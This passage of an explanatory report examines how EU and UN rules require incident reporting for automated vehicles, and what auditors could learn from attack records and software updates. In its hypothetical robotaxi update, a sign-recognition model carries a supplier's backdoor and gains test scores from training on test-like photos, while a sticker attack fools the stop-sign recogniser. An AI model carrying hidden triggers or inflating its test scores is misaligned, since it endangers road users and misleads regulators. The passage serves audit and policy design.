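|---|---|
| A collision with the system on that injures someone who needs medical help, sets off an airbag or causes damage above a threshold | Without delay |
| Driving outside the approved conditions, or failing to reach a safe stop when one is needed | One month |
| A change made to remove a serious danger that the maker has newly identified | One month |
| Cybersecurity events, tampering, misuse by passengers and maintenance problems | Yearly |

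The yearly report must also include all the events in the table, given as a rate per hour or per kilometre of automated driving. The US crash files contain no mileage, which is one of their main gaps. The regulation also counts some events without a crash, including emergency manoeuvres to avoid one, so a car that keeps braking just in time for pedestrians should show up in the reports. Authorities can ask for the data behind any report.

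The public gets much less, because the reports go to approval and market surveillance authorities and the Commission, and the regulation makes no provision for publishing them. Researchers can learn how often Europe's automated cars drive outside their approved conditions only if an authority or a maker releases the figure. The mileage and crash data that Waymo publishes voluntarily remain a better source for outsiders, although the company chooses what to include.

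The UN rules will require makers to report "critical and significant occurrences", according to Connected Automated Driving. How well this works will depend on the reporting thresholds and on what the car records. For each event on its list, the EU regulation requires the car to store the kind of event, the reason where appropriate, the date, the position, the time to within a second and the software version. The required data do not include camera images, so an investigator could not detect a sticker on a sign from this record alone.

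Monitoring also detects a fault only after it has affected how a vehicle drives. It works well for frequent faults and badly for a backdoor that nobody has yet triggered. It reveals rare and deadly faults only after someone has been hurt or killed, so it cannot replace tests before approval.

### What a useful record of an attack would contain

An ordinary incident report can record that an attack happened and still leave the next auditor guessing about the attacker. A report can improve a threat model only if it replaces some of those guesses with observations. The right-hand column below describes a hypothetical attack on the stop sign.

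| Question | Entry in the report |
|---|---|
| What did the attacker change? | One sticker covering a twentieth of the sign |
| What did the attacker need to know? | Nothing about the model; the design was already circulating |
| What did it cost? | A few euros and ten minutes |
| When did the attack work? | In daylight, on one software version, from less than 15 metres |
| What did the car do? | It slowed late and stopped past the line |
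| How did the company find out? | A reviewer examined images from 500 junction incidents |

The first entry would let an auditor set the limit on stickers at a level that at least one real attacker has reached. The next two would show that testing with white-box access alone is inadequate, since anyone could repeat the attack without understanding it. The last entry gives a rough idea of how often such attacks happen, which an attack found by accident would not. The record should also include failed attempts, because they show what people try.

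The EU's yearly report covers cybersecurity events and tampering, but only as rates. An auditor cannot fill in any line of the table from a figure such as two cybersecurity events per million kilometres. If the attack injures someone, the maker must report the collision at once, though it may not yet know that anyone altered the sign. An authority could also learn of the attack from the yearly reports on new attacks under UN Regulation No. 155. The US crash files would include only attacks that led to a reportable crash.

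None of these routes was designed to give auditors in other countries a detailed, comparable account. A shared scheme would have to decide how certain a maker must be before it reports. Fernández Llorca et al. point out that crash investigators look for a "probable cause", which requires less certainty than a criminal conviction. That standard seems right here too. If makers wait for proof that somebody meant to fool the car, they will report almost nothing, because physical evidence such as a torn sticker rarely proves intent.

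A reporting scheme also has to limit who can read what. Auditors need to know the kind of attack, its size and its effect, but few people need the attack's design. Makers will want assurance that competitors won't use their reports in advertising. The authority could remove company names before sharing reports, but there are so few robotaxi operators that readers may guess them anyway. Mandatory reporting would help more than anonymity, because when reporting is voluntary, a company that reports an attack looks worse than one that never checks for them.

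### Following one software update

Suppose the operator of an approved robotaxi service retrains its sign recogniser to read faded stop signs. To save time, its engineers start from a new image model bought from a supplier. The updated recogniser reads faded signs better, but it reads signs less accurately in snow, mistakes some pictures of stop signs in advertisements for real ones, and contains a backdoor that came with the supplier's model. It scores three points higher on the company's usual test, but two of those points come from training on photographs that closely resemble those in the test.

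The authority first has to find out that the update matters. Under the EU regulation, approved software has an identification number that must show which versions are relevant to approval. The maker defines the number and is the first to judge whether a new version alters a function covered by the rules. If the maker treats the retraining as a minor improvement, the car may not be tested again or have its safety case rechecked. Retraining can change a few million weights without changing any ordinary code, so it can look minor in a list of software changes.

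If the authority does examine the update, each remedy catches something different.

| Effect of the update | Fresh hidden test | Safety-case check | Monitoring | Shared attack records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse in snow | Yes, if the cases include snow | Yes, if the assessor asks about the new photographs | Yes, but only in winter | No |
| Stops for pictures of signs | Only if someone thought to include them | Perhaps | Yes, if the operator counts needless stops | Yes, if another operator has reported the trick |
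| Backdoor | No, unless a case happens to contain the trigger | It can show that the model came from outside | Not until somebody uses it | Yes, if another customer has found it |
| Two points gained from familiar photographs | Yes, with enough cases | Perhaps, from the training records | Hardly | No |

The backdoor is the most likely to go undetected. A safety-case check can prompt a white-box search by showing that the company bought the model, but nobody has a reliable method for that search. The company could reduce the danger by requiring the supplier to document its training data, or by starting from a model it trained itself.

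How easily an operator can detect a rise in needless stops depends on how it counts them. Suppose that 100 cars each drive 200 km a day, and that before an update they stopped needlessly once every 10,000 km. The operator would expect 14 such stops a week, or about 28 if the update doubled the rate. If the rate had not changed, 28 or more stops would occur by chance in fewer than one week in a thousand, so the operator can detect the problem within days and withdraw the update.

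The authority may not see it at all. If the faulty version is on the road for one month and the other eleven are normal, the yearly rate rises by

$$\frac{11 \times 1 + 1 \times 2}{12} - 1 \approx 8\%$$

which the operator could put down to busier streets. The EU regulation requires yearly figures for each type of vehicle and makes no mention of a breakdown by software version. Yet the cars must already store the version with every recorded event. If the Commission required makers to report events and kilometres separately for each version, an authority could see the doubled rate in the yearly report and ask what had changed that month.
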